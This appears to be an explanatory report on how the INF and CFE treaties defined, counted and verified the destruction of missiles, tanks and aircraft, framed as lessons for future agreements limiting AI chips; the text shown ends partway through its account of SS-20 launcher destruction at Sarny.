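# Witnessed destruction of missiles and tanks under the INF and CFE treaties, and what it offers for AI chips

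## The two treaties and what they required to be destroyed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty) and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) are arms control agreements from the last years of the Cold War. Under the INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The CFE Treaty of November 1990 limited how many tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could keep in Europe. Both treaties required states to dispose of the banned or surplus weapons by set procedures and gave the other side the right to send inspectors to watch.

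Missiles and tanks are mass-produced. An owner who wants to cheat can present wrecks in place of working weapons, or rebuild the weapons after the inspectors leave. Proposals to limit AI chips (accelerators built for training and running large AI models) raise the same problem. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would allow small clusters of chips and would count every broken or surplus chip as working until an international body had certified its destruction. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

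### The INF Treaty

The dispute behind the INF Treaty began in the mid-1970s, when the Soviet Union started to replace two older missiles with the SS-20. The SS-20 was mobile and accurate, carried three warheads instead of one, and could reach Western Europe and most of Asia. In late 1979 NATO decided to offer talks while preparing to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe: 464 ground-launched cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles.

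For much of the negotiation, the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over ceilings. The US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), which prints the treaty with a history of the talks, traces the offers. In November 1981, Reagan proposed that both sides give up all their intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union countered with a ceiling of 300 missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft for each side. At the end of 1985, the United States suggested 140 launchers each in Europe. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the two leaders agreed to limit each side's missiles to a total of 100 warheads, with none in Europe. Gorbachev did not agree to eliminate both intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles worldwide until July 1987.

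The INF Treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988. It gave the United States and the Soviet Union 18 months to eliminate their shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 kilometres) and three years to eliminate their intermediate-range ones (over 1,000 and up to 5,500 kilometres). In the treaty, "elimination" means permanently removing an item by an agreed procedure. The two states also had to eliminate the missiles' launchers, transport vehicles and launch canisters, and the fixed structures that sheltered them. Neither state could afterwards produce or flight-test missiles of the banned kinds.

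As of 1 November 1987, the United States declared 859 missiles to be destroyed and the Soviet Union declared 1,752. The final combined count was slightly higher, at 2,692. The ban did not cover missiles fired from ships or aircraft, or British and French missiles, which were excluded because the United States had insisted on a bilateral agreement.

### The CFE Treaty

Sixteen NATO states and six Warsaw Pact states signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. They wanted a balance of forces at lower levels, rather than the abolition of tanks, and an end to "the capability for launching surprise attack", in the words of the preamble to the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990).

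The ceilings covered five classes of weapon, known together as treaty-limited equipment (TLE): battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles such as personnel carriers and infantry fighting vehicles, artillery of 100 millimetres calibre and above, combat aircraft, and attack helicopters. They applied only in the "area of application", the land from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, so Soviet tanks in Siberia and American tanks in Texas did not count.

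Each group of states received the same ceilings, and since the Eastern group started with more equipment, equal ceilings meant unequal cuts. *Reduction Years*, a chapter of the official American history of CFE inspections, gives the holdings and the required cuts at signature:

| Class | Ceiling for each group | NATO held | NATO had to reduce | Eastern group held | Eastern group had to reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
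| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 5,949 | 33,191 | 13,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 4,631 | 42,949 | 12,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 2,334 | 26,953 | 6,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,939 | 0 | 8,372 | 1,572 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,736 | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
| All classes | 78,800 | 87,839 | 12,914 | 113,166 | 34,665 |

A second set of limits held any single state to about a third of the total for both groups, for example 13,300 tanks.

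The CFE Treaty uses "reduction" to mean removing an item from a state's counted holdings by an agreed procedure. The term covers more than destruction, because a state could also convert some vehicles to civilian use, put items on static display, or use a few other methods. A state's "reduction liability" was the minimum number of items it had to reduce in each class. It equalled the state's declared holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever was greater, minus the maximum level it had notified for itself within its group's ceiling. A state therefore could not lower its liability by quietly removing equipment between the two dates. The formula did not cover equipment that had left the treaty area before signature, and by then the Soviet Union had moved more than 57,000 items east of the Urals.

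NATO's 12,914 items include about 2,750 that the group ceilings did not require, because its members set lower maximum levels for themselves. More than half of the 12,914 had belonged to the East German army and came to NATO with German unification. The two groups' liabilities total 47,579 items. *The Treaty and the Mission*, the opening chapter of the same history, puts the obligation at "more than 38,500" weapons. The class-by-class figures are the better guide because readers can check them against the ceilings.

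The treaty assigned liabilities to individual states, which caused trouble when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, before the treaty was in force. The Soviet Union had been liable for roughly 19,700 of the Eastern group's items, and NATO's members would not ratify until the new states accepted that liability. In May 1992, at Tashkent, the new states divided the Soviet arsenal and agreed ceilings for each, which allowed ratification to proceed. But when the parties exchanged data that December, the successor states' declared liabilities fell short of the Soviet figure by 1,789 tanks and 819 armoured combat vehicles. Armenia and Azerbaijan, then in heavy fighting, had declared no liability at all, and in parts of the Caucasus nobody would claim the worn-out equipment that Russian troops had left behind.

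The parties applied the CFE treaty provisionally from 17 July 1992, and it entered into force on 9 November. Membership grew to 30 states as successor states took the place of the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia. The parties had 40 months to complete their reductions. In every class of equipment, they had to complete a quarter of the required reductions within 16 months and 60 percent within 28.

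### A ban and a ceiling

For an inspector, the main difference between the two treaties was whether finding a single weapon could prove a violation. Under the INF treaty, the Soviet Union had no right to an operational SS-20 anywhere after the three-year elimination period, so finding one would have been enough. The CFE treaty allowed the Eastern group 20,000 tanks, and a tank over the limit would have looked like any other, so finding one in a shed in Poland proved nothing by itself. To show a breach, an inspector had to know how many tanks a state held across the whole treaty area, but could see only those at the site being inspected.

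The CFE ceiling also allowed states to go on building, repairing and storing tanks, and a tank still in the factory did not count toward the limit. States could therefore legally keep the workshops, crews and spare parts that might return an incompletely destroyed tank to service. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, a rebuilt SS-20 would have had no lawful launcher or base, and its owner could not legally have flight-tested it.

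The INF ban had an exception. Article VI allowed each side to build one type of permitted ballistic missile with a stage that looked like a stage of a banned one, provided the two stages were not interchangeable. Because the Soviet factory at Votkinsk assembled such a missile, American inspectors had the right to watch the factory's gates for up to 13 years.

A ban is easier to check than a ceiling, but a small violation that goes undetected probably matters more under a ban. A state that hid 50 nuclear missiles would have kept a serious capability, whereas 50 tanks above a ceiling of 20,000 would exceed it by only 0.25 percent.

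### Inspectors, committees and satellites

The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) within its Department of Defense in January 1988. Under the INF Treaty, the agency inspected Soviet sites and escorted Soviet inspectors around American ones. *Initial Preparations*, another chapter of the official history, recounts that President George H. W. Bush instructed OSIA on 29 May 1990, almost six months before the CFE signing, to prepare for inspections under that treaty as well. The same directive told the agency to plan for treaties on chemical weapons, strategic missiles and nuclear testing. Its staff grew to 760 between 1991 and 1994, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* by Harahan, the agency's historian.

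The INF Treaty began with two inspecting states, while the CFE Treaty had dozens of parties, each with its own inspection rights. Allies could easily have used those rights to inspect the same bases, so NATO set up a Verification Coordinating Committee in 1990 to divide the inspections among its members and pool the results. Quotas limited how many inspections of ordinary military sites a state had to accept, but inspections of reduction had no quota and the host could not refuse them.

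Each treaty also had a forum for disputes. The two INF parties used the Special Verification Commission, and the CFE states met in the Joint Consultative Group (JCG). The JCG dealt with suspected violations, differences of interpretation and technical questions. It decided by consensus, which the treaty defines as the absence of any objection, so one state could block a decision. It could also approve new ways of destroying equipment. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, a commentary on the CFE Treaty's reduction rules, some states that had to reduce large amounts of equipment had asked for this option because they feared the listed procedures would be burdensome in practice.

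The parties also monitored compliance through "national technical means", the diplomatic term for a state's own remote monitoring, mainly by satellite. Both treaties forbade the parties to interfere with it or hide things from it. The INF Treaty added an unusual duty at bases for road-mobile missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres, which it did not ban. Up to six times a year, each side could ask the other to open the roofs of the launcher shelters at one base within six hours and leave the missiles in plain view. The CFE Treaty had no such rule, but the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains that the treaty's drafters also expected satellites, declarations and on-site inspection to work together.

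### The two aims of every procedure

The protocols to both treaties give extensive instructions for cutting, burning and crushing weapons. These instructions are meant to keep the count reliable, so that one real weapon is gone for every item a state strikes off its list, and to prevent anyone from putting that weapon back into service.

Several CFE rules kept the count of reductions accurate. A state could reduce only equipment of the kind and in the area that it had declared at signature, so it earned no credit for old tanks brought in from elsewhere. It also had to present each item as a "complete assembly", with its listed main parts joined together. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that without this rule, a state could have gathered parts from derelict vehicles and passed them off as a weapon it had already taken apart. An inspector who saw only scrap could judge whether it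 was repairable, but could not tell whether it had recently been a working tank.

The CFE Treaty's Protocol on Reduction set a general standard for permanence in addition to its detailed instructions. States had to reduce equipment in a way that prevented its further military use or restoration, unless the protocol provided otherwise. This standard mattered most where the detailed instructions were unclear.

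The detailed instructions specified the result but let the owner choose the tool. *Reductions*, another section of the official history, gives the example of a cut. The protocol specified its length and place, and the state chose how to make it. The INF Treaty's accounting rule combined the two aims. A missile stayed in the count until its owner had completed the whole elimination procedure and notified the other side, and the inspectors at the site had to determine that the required steps had taken place.

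## Deciding which weapons counted

The parties had to agree on what counted as a missile or a tank before inspectors could watch any being destroyed. They needed tests that would lead both sides to the same conclusion about an object, even if its owner described its purpose differently. Both treaties combined general definitions with lists of named types. They also had a type rule, under which every item of a listed type counted unless the treaty made an express exception.

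### Missiles

The INF Treaty defined its missiles by range, which nobody can tell by looking at a parked missile. The treaty text in the US State Department edition therefore gives a rule for determining the range of each kind. The range of a ballistic missile, which is unpowered for most of its flight, was the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it. The range of a cruise missile, which flies under power like an aircraft, was the distance it could cover in its standard design mode before its fuel ran out. The ballistic rule was easier to check because a rival could track a test flight from abroad. To check the cruise missile rule, an outsider had to know or estimate the missile's fuel load and consumption.

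These rules applied only to missiles that the treaty did not name. Article III listed the existing types, so nobody had to argue about their range:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range | Pershing II, BGM-109G cruise missile | SS-20, SS-4, SS-5 |
| Shorter-range | Pershing IA | SS-12, SS-23 |

The article gave both the Soviet and American designations for the Soviet missiles, because the two sides used different names. The missile NATO called the SS-20, for example, was the Soviet RSD-10. Another article named two missiles that had been tested but never deployed, the American Pershing IB and the Soviet SSC-X-4, and required the two countries to eliminate them within six months.

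If a state had flight-tested or deployed one missile to deliver weapons, all missiles of that type counted as weapon carriers, so the state could not save an individual SS-20 from elimination by arguing that the missile had never carried a warhead. If one missile of a type had intermediate range, all missiles of that type counted as intermediate-range. Once a launcher had held or fired a particular type of missile, every launcher of the same type counted as a launcher for that missile.

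The treaty also set rules for counting missiles that an inspector could not see whole. If a state stored or moved a ballistic missile in separate stages, the longest stage counted as a complete missile. A launch canister of the type used for an intermediate-range missile counted as a missile unless the owner proved to the other side's satisfaction that it was empty. A cruise missile's airframe also counted as a missile. These rules prevented a state from lowering its count by taking missiles apart.

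A Memorandum of Understanding attached to the treaty gave the number, location and technical characteristics of the listed items, along with photographs. The two states updated the data every six months. The memorandum also listed the maximum number of warheads for each type of missile, and the treaty counted every missile of that type as carrying the maximum, so inspectors did not have to look inside the nose cone.

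The treaty exempted missiles developed and tested solely to intercept objects in the air or in space. Each side could also keep up to 35 launchers for research rockets, if the launchers were fixed above ground at named sites and the rockets used no stages from the banned missiles. Inspectors had no right to visit those sites.

The Article VI exception was the most awkward for inspectors. It allowed a permitted missile to have a stage that resembled a stage of a banned missile, but only if the banned missile had more than one stage, and only one of those stages could have a lookalike. Inspectors could not tell from the outside whether the two stages were interchangeable, because that depended on internal design and fittings. Under the counting rule, a single stage could count as a whole missile, so a permitted stage in a shed might have looked like proof of a violation. Monitoring at Votkinsk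 dealt with this problem where the missiles were assembled.

### Tanks, armoured vehicles and guns

The CFE Treaty had no equivalent of a flight test. Its definitions draw on both technical characteristics and military functions, as Koulik and Kokoski (1991), in *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, point out. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* sets these thresholds for ground equipment:

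| Category | Physical test | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tank | Tracks; at least 16.5 tonnes unladen; a gun of at least 75 mm that turns through 360 degrees | Heavy direct fire; not primarily for carrying troops |
| Armoured personnel carrier | As a rule, a weapon under 20 mm | Carries an infantry squad |
| Armoured infantry fighting vehicle | A cannon of at least 20 mm | Carries an infantry squad, which can normally fire from inside |
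| Heavy armament combat vehicle | At least 6 tonnes unladen; a direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm | Any armoured combat vehicle that fits none of the definitions above |
| Artillery | Calibre of at least 100 mm | Mainly indirect fire at ground targets |

The three middle rows make up the class of armoured combat vehicles. "Unladen" weight leaves out ammunition, fuel, crew, tools, spare parts and removable reactive armour, so a state could not change a vehicle's category by loading or unloading it.

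The definitions of aircraft and helicopters contained no such numbers. A combat aircraft was one armed and equipped to attack targets, or any version of such an aircraft, including reconnaissance versions. An attack helicopter was one that could fire guided weapons and had an integrated system for aiming and controlling them. Much of that equipment is inside the airframe, where an inspector walking past would not see it.

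For tanks and artillery, the general description took precedence over the measurements. The White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), which sent the treaty to the US Senate with a detailed analysis, explains why. A state might one day build a vehicle that did a tank's job with a gun that was more effective despite being smaller than 75 millimetres. The other states could then propose changing the numbers in the JCG to include it, but any state, including the one that built the vehicle, could block the change.

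Negotiation also affected which weapons counted. The negotiators left a Soviet 100-millimetre antitank gun off the list, although it met the calibre threshold for artillery and could fire indirectly, though not accurately. They also agreed that any future large-calibre direct-fire weapon with an effective secondary capability for indirect fire would count.

The Centauro, an Italian armoured vehicle still in development when the states signed the treaty, was a borderline case. It met the tank criteria for weight, calibre, traverse and function, since it weighed more than 20 tonnes, carried a 105-millimetre gun in a fully rotating turret, and was designed to fight rather than to carry troops. But it had eight wheels, and the main test for a tank required tracks. Without a further rule, it would have counted as a heavy armament combat vehicle, because it had a large direct-fire gun and weighed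 more than 6 tonnes.

The negotiators closed this gap with a sentence under which any wheeled vehicle that entered service later and met all the other criteria would count as a battle tank. According to the White House analysis, they added it because they had agreed that the Centauro should count as a tank. Each Centauro would therefore count toward Italy's tank limit. If it had been classed as a heavy armament combat vehicle, it would have counted toward NATO's sub-ceiling of 1,500 for such vehicles and its overall ceiling for armoured combat vehicles.

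The treaty lists two older Soviet vehicles, the PT-76 and the SU-100, as heavy armament combat vehicles rather than battle tanks, although soldiers had long used them much like tanks. The PT-76, a light amphibious tank, had tracks and a 76-millimetre gun in a rotating turret, but it weighed less than the 16.5-tonne threshold. The SU-100 weighed about twice the threshold and had a 100-millimetre gun, but the gun was mounted in the hull and could not turn full circle.

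### Lists, photographs and look-alikes

The *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) lists the types of weapon that the parties agreed met the definitions. It names 21 types of tank, from the wartime T-34 to the American M-1, as well as the types in the other classes. An inspector who identified a vehicle as a T-72 therefore knew that it was a battle tank, and usually did not have to weigh it or measure its gun.

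The type rule kept these lists short. *Article XXII*, a part of the US government's commentary that also covers the protocol, gives the example of the M-60 tank. The tank is listed only as "M-60", but this entry also covers the M-60A1, the M-60A3 and every other version. A listed tank still counted if a state modified and renamed it.

Armoured carriers needed a looser rule, because armies build command posts, radio vehicles and repair vehicles on the same chassis. The treaty calls these vehicles "look-alikes" if they look like a carrier it limits but have no gun of 20 millimetres or more and cannot carry an infantry squad. States had to report look-alikes and open them to inspection, but did not have to count them toward the ceilings.

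A vehicle qualified as a look-alike only if the protocol named its version. The BTR-40, a Soviet troop carrier, had one listed look-alike, the BTR-40 CP. Every other version of the BTR-40 counted, even one that could no longer carry troops. Because the list was closed, inspectors didn't have to argue over each vehicle's purpose, but they still had to identify its version.

Each state chose one model of each type as an "exemplar" and supplied photographs of its side, front and top. The protocol required black-and-white prints of 13 by 18 centimetres. The object had to fill at least 80 percent of the frame's width or height, with a gauge marked in half-metres beside it. For look-alikes, states also had to show the part of the interior that distinguished the vehicle from a troop carrier. They labelled the side view with basic data, which for a tank were its type, national name, gun calibre and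 unladen weight.

The parties exchanged these pictures in Vienna on 18 November 1990, the day before they signed the treaty. Each state was responsible only for its own data, and accepting the lists did not mean vouching for another state's. To limit the number of photographs, the protocol did not require separate pictures of versions with no significant external differences from the exemplar.

Armoured ambulances counted as neither limited carriers nor look-alikes, because the Geneva Convention gives ambulances a special status. The ordinary reporting rules therefore did not cover them, even though they were built on military chassis. The parties' first review conference, in May 1996, was still looking for ways to make them more visible. Its final document, which accompanies the treaty text in *CFE Treaty* (1990), refers the matter to the JCG.

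### Equipment that the treaty exempted

A vehicle could meet the definition of a tank and still not count. Article III exempted equipment in seven situations:

- it was still in manufacture;
- its owner used it only for research and development;
- it belonged to a historical collection;
- its owner had withdrawn it from service and it was awaiting disposal;
- it was awaiting export or undergoing refurbishment for export;
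- an internal security force held it, in the case of armoured combat vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters;
- it was crossing the treaty area within seven days.

A state could have used any exemption to keep surplus weapons out of the count, so the treaty restricted several exemptions. A state could keep withdrawn equipment at no more than eight declared sites, and the total could not exceed 1 percent of its holdings or 250 items, whichever was greater. Internal security forces could keep no more than 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles outside the count, and they had no exemption for tanks or artillery.

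A general rule also required every exemption to fit the state's "normal practices". *Article III*, the US commentary on the counting rules, gives the example of a state that had kept about 50 tanks for research for years and then declared 500. The other parties could treat the extra tanks as a breach. Once a state had reported an unusually high number in three successive annual exchanges, it had to explain the number in the JCG on request, although other states could ask questions earlier.

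According to the commentary, a state that claims an exemption must prove it. The Soviet Union rejected this broad reading of the counting rule and claimed that equipment held by its naval infantry, coastal defence, civil defence and rocket forces did not count. The dispute delayed ratification for months.

### Changing a weapon's category

The CFE Treaty also let states remove some weapons from the count by altering them. Article VIII treated three such alterations as forms of reduction, so a state could use them to meet its reduction liability without scrapping the vehicle or aircraft. The INF Treaty had no comparable option, since no modification could turn an SS-20 into a permitted missile.

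#### The MT-LB carrier

The MT-LB was a lightly armoured tracked vehicle that the Soviet Union used mostly to tow antitank guns, though some carried troops, especially in snowy northern regions. According to *Article XXII*, Soviet negotiators wanted to keep the MT-LB out of the treaty. NATO eventually agreed to exclude those the Soviet Union had modified so that they could not carry a squad, and the Soviet Union agreed to count the rest.

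Modifying an MT-LB only required taking out the seats along the left side and welding ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. The owner had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to do the work, and could do it away from the reduction sites where foreign inspectors had a right to watch. The footnote that set out the procedure required no certificate. The owner reported modified vehicles as look-alikes and unmodified ones as personnel carriers.

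This footnote excluded 8,900 Soviet MT-LBs from the count, because the Soviet Union declared that only 1,300 of its 10,200 were still unmodified when it signed the treaty. If all the MT-LBs had counted and the ceiling had stayed the same, the Eastern group would have had to reduce its armoured combat vehicles by 21,849 instead of 12,949.

The US commentary argues that the change was as effective at removing the MT-LB's capacity to carry troops as the modifications to many Western look-alikes were. That is a reasonable defence of treating the vehicles equally, but it does not show that the change was permanent. A workshop could cut the welds, remove the racks and refit the seats. An inspector would have to look inside to see this, because it would not be visible from outside or by satellite.

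#### Attack helicopters

A state could turn a multi-purpose attack helicopter into a "combat support helicopter", which did not count toward the CFE limits. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Categorisation of Combat Helicopters* (1990) required the state to remove the launchers and special mountings for guided weapons. A mounting that was part of the airframe could stay if the state made it unusable for guided weapons. The state also had to remove the systems that aimed and controlled those weapons, including the wiring. The helicopter could keep its guns and unguided rockets.

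Specialised attack helicopters, designed mainly for guided weapons, could not change category. The Soviet Union obtained one exception for up to 100 Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters equipped for tasks such as reconnaissance. Any beyond that number counted, whatever their equipment.

#### Trainer aircraft

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions* (1990) covered seven types of two-seat Soviet-designed trainers, including versions of the MiG-21 and MiG-23. Each state could reclassify up to 550 aircraft and remove them from its count, including no more than 130 MiG-25 trainers. To reclassify an aircraft, the state had to remove its weapon mountings, weapon controls, aiming equipment, and electronic warfare and reconnaissance systems. It also had to remove the associated wiring or, where that was impractical, cut out the sections it could reach.

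NATO's members chose not to use this option. They trained pilots on two-seat versions of modern fighters such as the F-16, which were too valuable in combat to disarm. The option mattered to the Eastern group because 550 aircraft was about a third of the 1,572 it had to remove.

#### Certification and reversal

Each country certified its own altered helicopters and trainer aircraft. Before altering the first aircraft of a model, it normally had to give the other parties 42 days' notice, with a diagram of the weapon systems, a list of the parts it would remove, and photographs of each part's position before and after removal. If an aircraft had never carried the listed equipment, certification alone was enough.

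Other states could inspect the certification, and the owner could not refuse. For trainers, according to the US commentary, other states could check the result but had no right to watch the disarming itself. If no one formally objected within 30 days of the owner's notice of completion, the change took effect, whether or not anyone had inspected the aircraft.

Neither protocol set out a way to restore an aircraft to combat use. An owner with the parts could presumably refit the mountings, electronics and wiring, since the airframe and engines remained intact. A helicopter with any of the listed features belonged in the attack category, so an owner who refitted them would have had to count it again. Inspectors had to look inside the helicopter to catch an owner who didn't, and the treaty let them do so with any combat support helicopter whose type also appeared on the multi-purpose attack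 list. The helicopter protocol, unlike the trainer protocol, also required the manufacturer's serial number to remain stamped into a main part of the airframe, which let inspectors identify the same helicopter later.

### The OT-62 without a turret

The lists and photographs could still fail to match an ordinary vehicle. In November 1993, American inspectors at Trencin in Slovakia found that 10 of 38 OT-62 personnel carriers awaiting destruction had no machine-gun turret. They recorded an "ambiguity", a formal note that something might not meet the treaty. The Slovak escort explained that only the "A" model had a turret. The American team leader replied that the OT-62 photographs exchanged under the treaty showed one.

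The missing turret did not affect whether the vehicles counted. The *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* lists the OT-62 as a personnel carrier, the type rule covered all its versions except the named look-alikes, and the definition of a personnel carrier did not require a turret. The missing turret caused trouble at destruction, because a state had to present each vehicle as a complete assembly and the inspectors had only the photographs from which to judge what a complete OT-62 looked like.

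The photograph rules required separate pictures of any version with significant external differences, and a missing turret is plainly such a difference. A second set of photographs in 1990 would probably have prevented the dispute. The JCG later settled it by approving a new item, "OT-62, without turret".

The treaty provided for updates to its lists. When a new type or version entered service in the treaty area, its owner had to notify the other parties and supply data and photographs, and the parties had to begin updating the lists within 60 days. Updates did not count as amendments, so they did not need ratification. Yet the 1996 review conference found that nobody had updated the protocol since the treaty was concluded, so the JCG either approved the turretless OT-62 later or approved it without revising the protocol. The conference instructed the JCG to correct the inaccuracies and to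 consider a yearly update and an electronic version of the lists.

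## How missiles and launchers were destroyed under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's Elimination Protocol set a separate procedure for each type of missile and for the equipment that went with it. An SS-20 missile, its canister, launcher, transporter vehicle and shelter each had their own procedure. Earlier arms control agreements had set a single procedure for a whole class of weapons, according to the analysis in the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988).

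The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (Federation of American Scientists, 1987) let the two states agree on a different procedure if it achieved the same result. They could also adjust details without amending the treaty.

Most of the destruction took place at 12 sites. The United States used three at home and one in West Germany, and the Soviet Union used eight on its own territory. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Elimination Inspections*, a chapter of the official OSIA history, lists what each site handled.

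### Missiles, canisters and shelters

The procedure for a missile depended mainly on how it was propelled:

| Missiles | What the owner had to do | Main sites |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-fuel: Pershing IA and II | Burn or blow up the stages, destroy what was left of them, and crush the front section | Longhorn, Pueblo |
| Solid-fuel: SS-20, SS-12, SS-23 | The same, though the front section of an SS-12 or SS-23 could be blown up with the missile | Kapustin Yar, Saryozek |
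| Liquid-fuel: SS-4, SS-5 | Cut off the engine nozzles, and cut the fuel tanks and instrument compartment in two | Lesnaya |
| Cruise: BGM-109G, SSC-X-4 | Split the airframe lengthwise, cut off the wings and tail, and crush the front section | Davis-Monthan, Jelgava |

Solid fuel is packed into the motor case and can't be drained, so the owner had to burn or detonate it. The owner then had to burn, crush, flatten or blow up any fuel, nozzles or motor cases that survived. Otherwise, a factory might have refilled the empty motor cases.

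An empty liquid-fuel missile is mostly metal tanks, which a crew can cut up without burning anything. The Soviet Union had to cut every tank of an SS-4 or SS-5 into two roughly equal pieces. It also had to crush the SS-4's front section, but not the SS-5's.

The Protocol does not explain why cruise missiles had to be cut lengthwise. A likely reason is that a crosswise cut leaves a short circular seam, which a workshop could close with a sleeve, while a lengthwise cut opens the whole body, including the frames that hold its shape. At Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, crews drained the fuel and then sawed the missiles and canisters in half. In *The INF Treaty*, OSIA's director, Roland Lajoie, says the work continued day and night, usually over a single weekend, and the Soviet inspectors then flew home until the next batch was ready.

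The rule for launch canisters was looser. The owner could crush them, flatten them, cut them in two or blow them up, and an SS-20 canister could be destroyed with the missile still inside.

Shelters and other fixed structures had to be destroyed where they stood. The owner took down the building and then dug up or blew up its foundation. The remains had to stay visible to satellites for six months or until inspectors had visited, whichever came first.

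The treaty also required the destruction of training missiles, which were full-size but inert. A training launcher had to be cut at the same place on its chassis as a real one. The other side had no right to watch the destruction of training items and could check only the result.

### Why cuts had to avoid the joints

The Protocol repeatedly requires cuts to be made "at locations that are not assembly joints". An assembly joint is a place where the manufacturer fastened two parts together. If a crew separated a launcher's lifting arm at such a joint, both parts would be undamaged, and a mechanic could put them back together with new bolts.

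A part cut through the middle had to be replaced or repaired, and repair meant lining up the halves, welding them and restoring enough strength to lift a missile weighing many tonnes. The White House analysis claims only that the rule made reassembly "substantially more difficult", which is fair, since a state with a good heavy workshop could still have repaired some of the pieces.

The Protocol usually also required the two pieces to be of "approximately equal size", so an owner could not trim a few centimetres off the end of a part and count it as cut.

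Neither rule applied to the chassis of Soviet launchers. For these, the Protocol gave measurements instead:

| Launcher | Cut to the chassis or body |
|---|---|
| Pershing IA, Pershing II, BGM-109G | Into two roughly equal pieces, away from a joint |
| SS-20 | Remove at least 0.78 m behind the rear axle |
| SS-23 | Remove at least 0.85 m behind the rear axle |
| SS-12 | Remove at least 1.10 m behind the rear axle |
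| SSC-X-4 | Cut no more than 0.70 m behind the rear axle |

*The Economist* joked that verifiers would need "tape measures as well as hard hats", in an article that the New Zealand newspaper The Press carried as *How to destroy missiles* (1988). For the SSC-X-4 launcher, the Protocol limited how much chassis could remain behind the axle, so an inspector could check compliance at any later date by measuring the vehicle. For the other three Soviet launchers, it specified the length of the piece removed, so an inspector who had not seen that piece would have needed to know the original length of the chassis.

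### A Pershing stage at Longhorn

The United States destroyed its first missiles under the treaty on 8 September 1988, at the Longhorn Army Ammunition Plant in East Texas. It used static firing, which means burning out a rocket motor while fixed to a stand on the ground. The Protocol does not use the term "static firing", but the White House analysis treats it as a form of burning and notes that the United States had usually destroyed missiles this way.

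The warhead and guidance equipment had already been removed when the missile reached the plant. Twelve Soviet inspectors examined two Pershing IA stages, according to the OSIA history on the Federation of American Scientists site. The Protocol required an inspector to record the type and number of items and confirm that the stages carried no data-collecting instruments. Engineers also use static firings to test new motors, so with sensors attached, the destruction could also have served as a test. An inspector then had to watch the stages continuously until the fire went out.

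Workers bolted the stages to the stands to hold them against their own thrust, then ignited them. Frances Farenthold, in *A Breakthrough in Arms Control*, describes the scene from the press area 1,600 feet (about 490 metres) away, where the reporters wore earplugs and the vibration shook them from head to foot. The Soviet inspectors watched from a bunker at 900 feet.

The burn left a hot, empty casing. A vehicle towed it to a crusher while the Soviet and American teams followed on foot, which looked to Farenthold like a funeral procession. Lajoie recounts that the Army buried the flattened casing on its own land. The two sides then confirmed in writing what had been destroyed. The last Pershing II was destroyed the same way in May 1991, ending with a nine-ton first-stage motor.

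The Soviet Union preferred to destroy its missiles with explosives. At the Kapustin Yar test range, crews blew up the first three SS-20s using dynamite and the missiles' own propellant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'A Changing Relationship'*. Destroying a missile in its canister also meant the crew didn't have to handle it. Soviet officials had at first told the Americans that an SS-20 was too unstable ever to leave its climate-controlled canister, but they later took one out for measurement.

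Blowing up a missile was quicker than static firing because it could destroy the fuel, the motor cases and the canister at once. But it left little to examine, so inspectors had to be sure of the missile's identity before the blast. At Kapustin Yar, the Soviet crew opened both ends of the canister so that Lajoie's team could measure what was inside. The front sections were destroyed separately. On the last day of SS-20 eliminations, in May 1991, the crew crushed two front sections before detonating the final two missiles.

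### An SS-20 launcher at Sarny

The SS-20's launcher was a large wheeled vehicle that carried the missile, raised it upright and fired it. The Soviet Union destroyed these launchers at a base near Sarny in western Ukraine and had begun doing so by 9 August 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

Launchers had to leave their bases in complete military units, which made it easier for the other side to track what had left and what remained. For the SS-20, these units were regiments of two or three battalions, as Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, and each move had to be finished within 25 days. The Soviet Union had to give 30 days' notice before starting to destroy the launchers.

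At Sarny, an American inspector recorded the type and number of vehicles. The Protocol then required the Soviet crew to:

1. remove the erector-launcher mechanism, which raised the missile, from the chassis;
2. cut every component of that mechanism into two roughly equal pieces, away from the joints;
3. remove the launch support equipment, including the instrument compartments on the outside of the vehicle;
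4. cut off the mountings that had held the mechanism, along with the levelling supports that steadied the vehicle during a launch;
5. cut the levelling supports in two, away from the joints;
6. cut at least 0.78 metres off the chassis behind the rear axle.

A photograph in the Federation of American Scientists' *Elimination Schedules* shows Soviet soldiers making the last of these cuts, and the caption calls the piece the "trunion block". A trunnion is a pivot, so the piece probably held the mounting on which the erector turned. If so, cutting off the 0.78 metres removed the part of the chassis that a new erector would have needed most.

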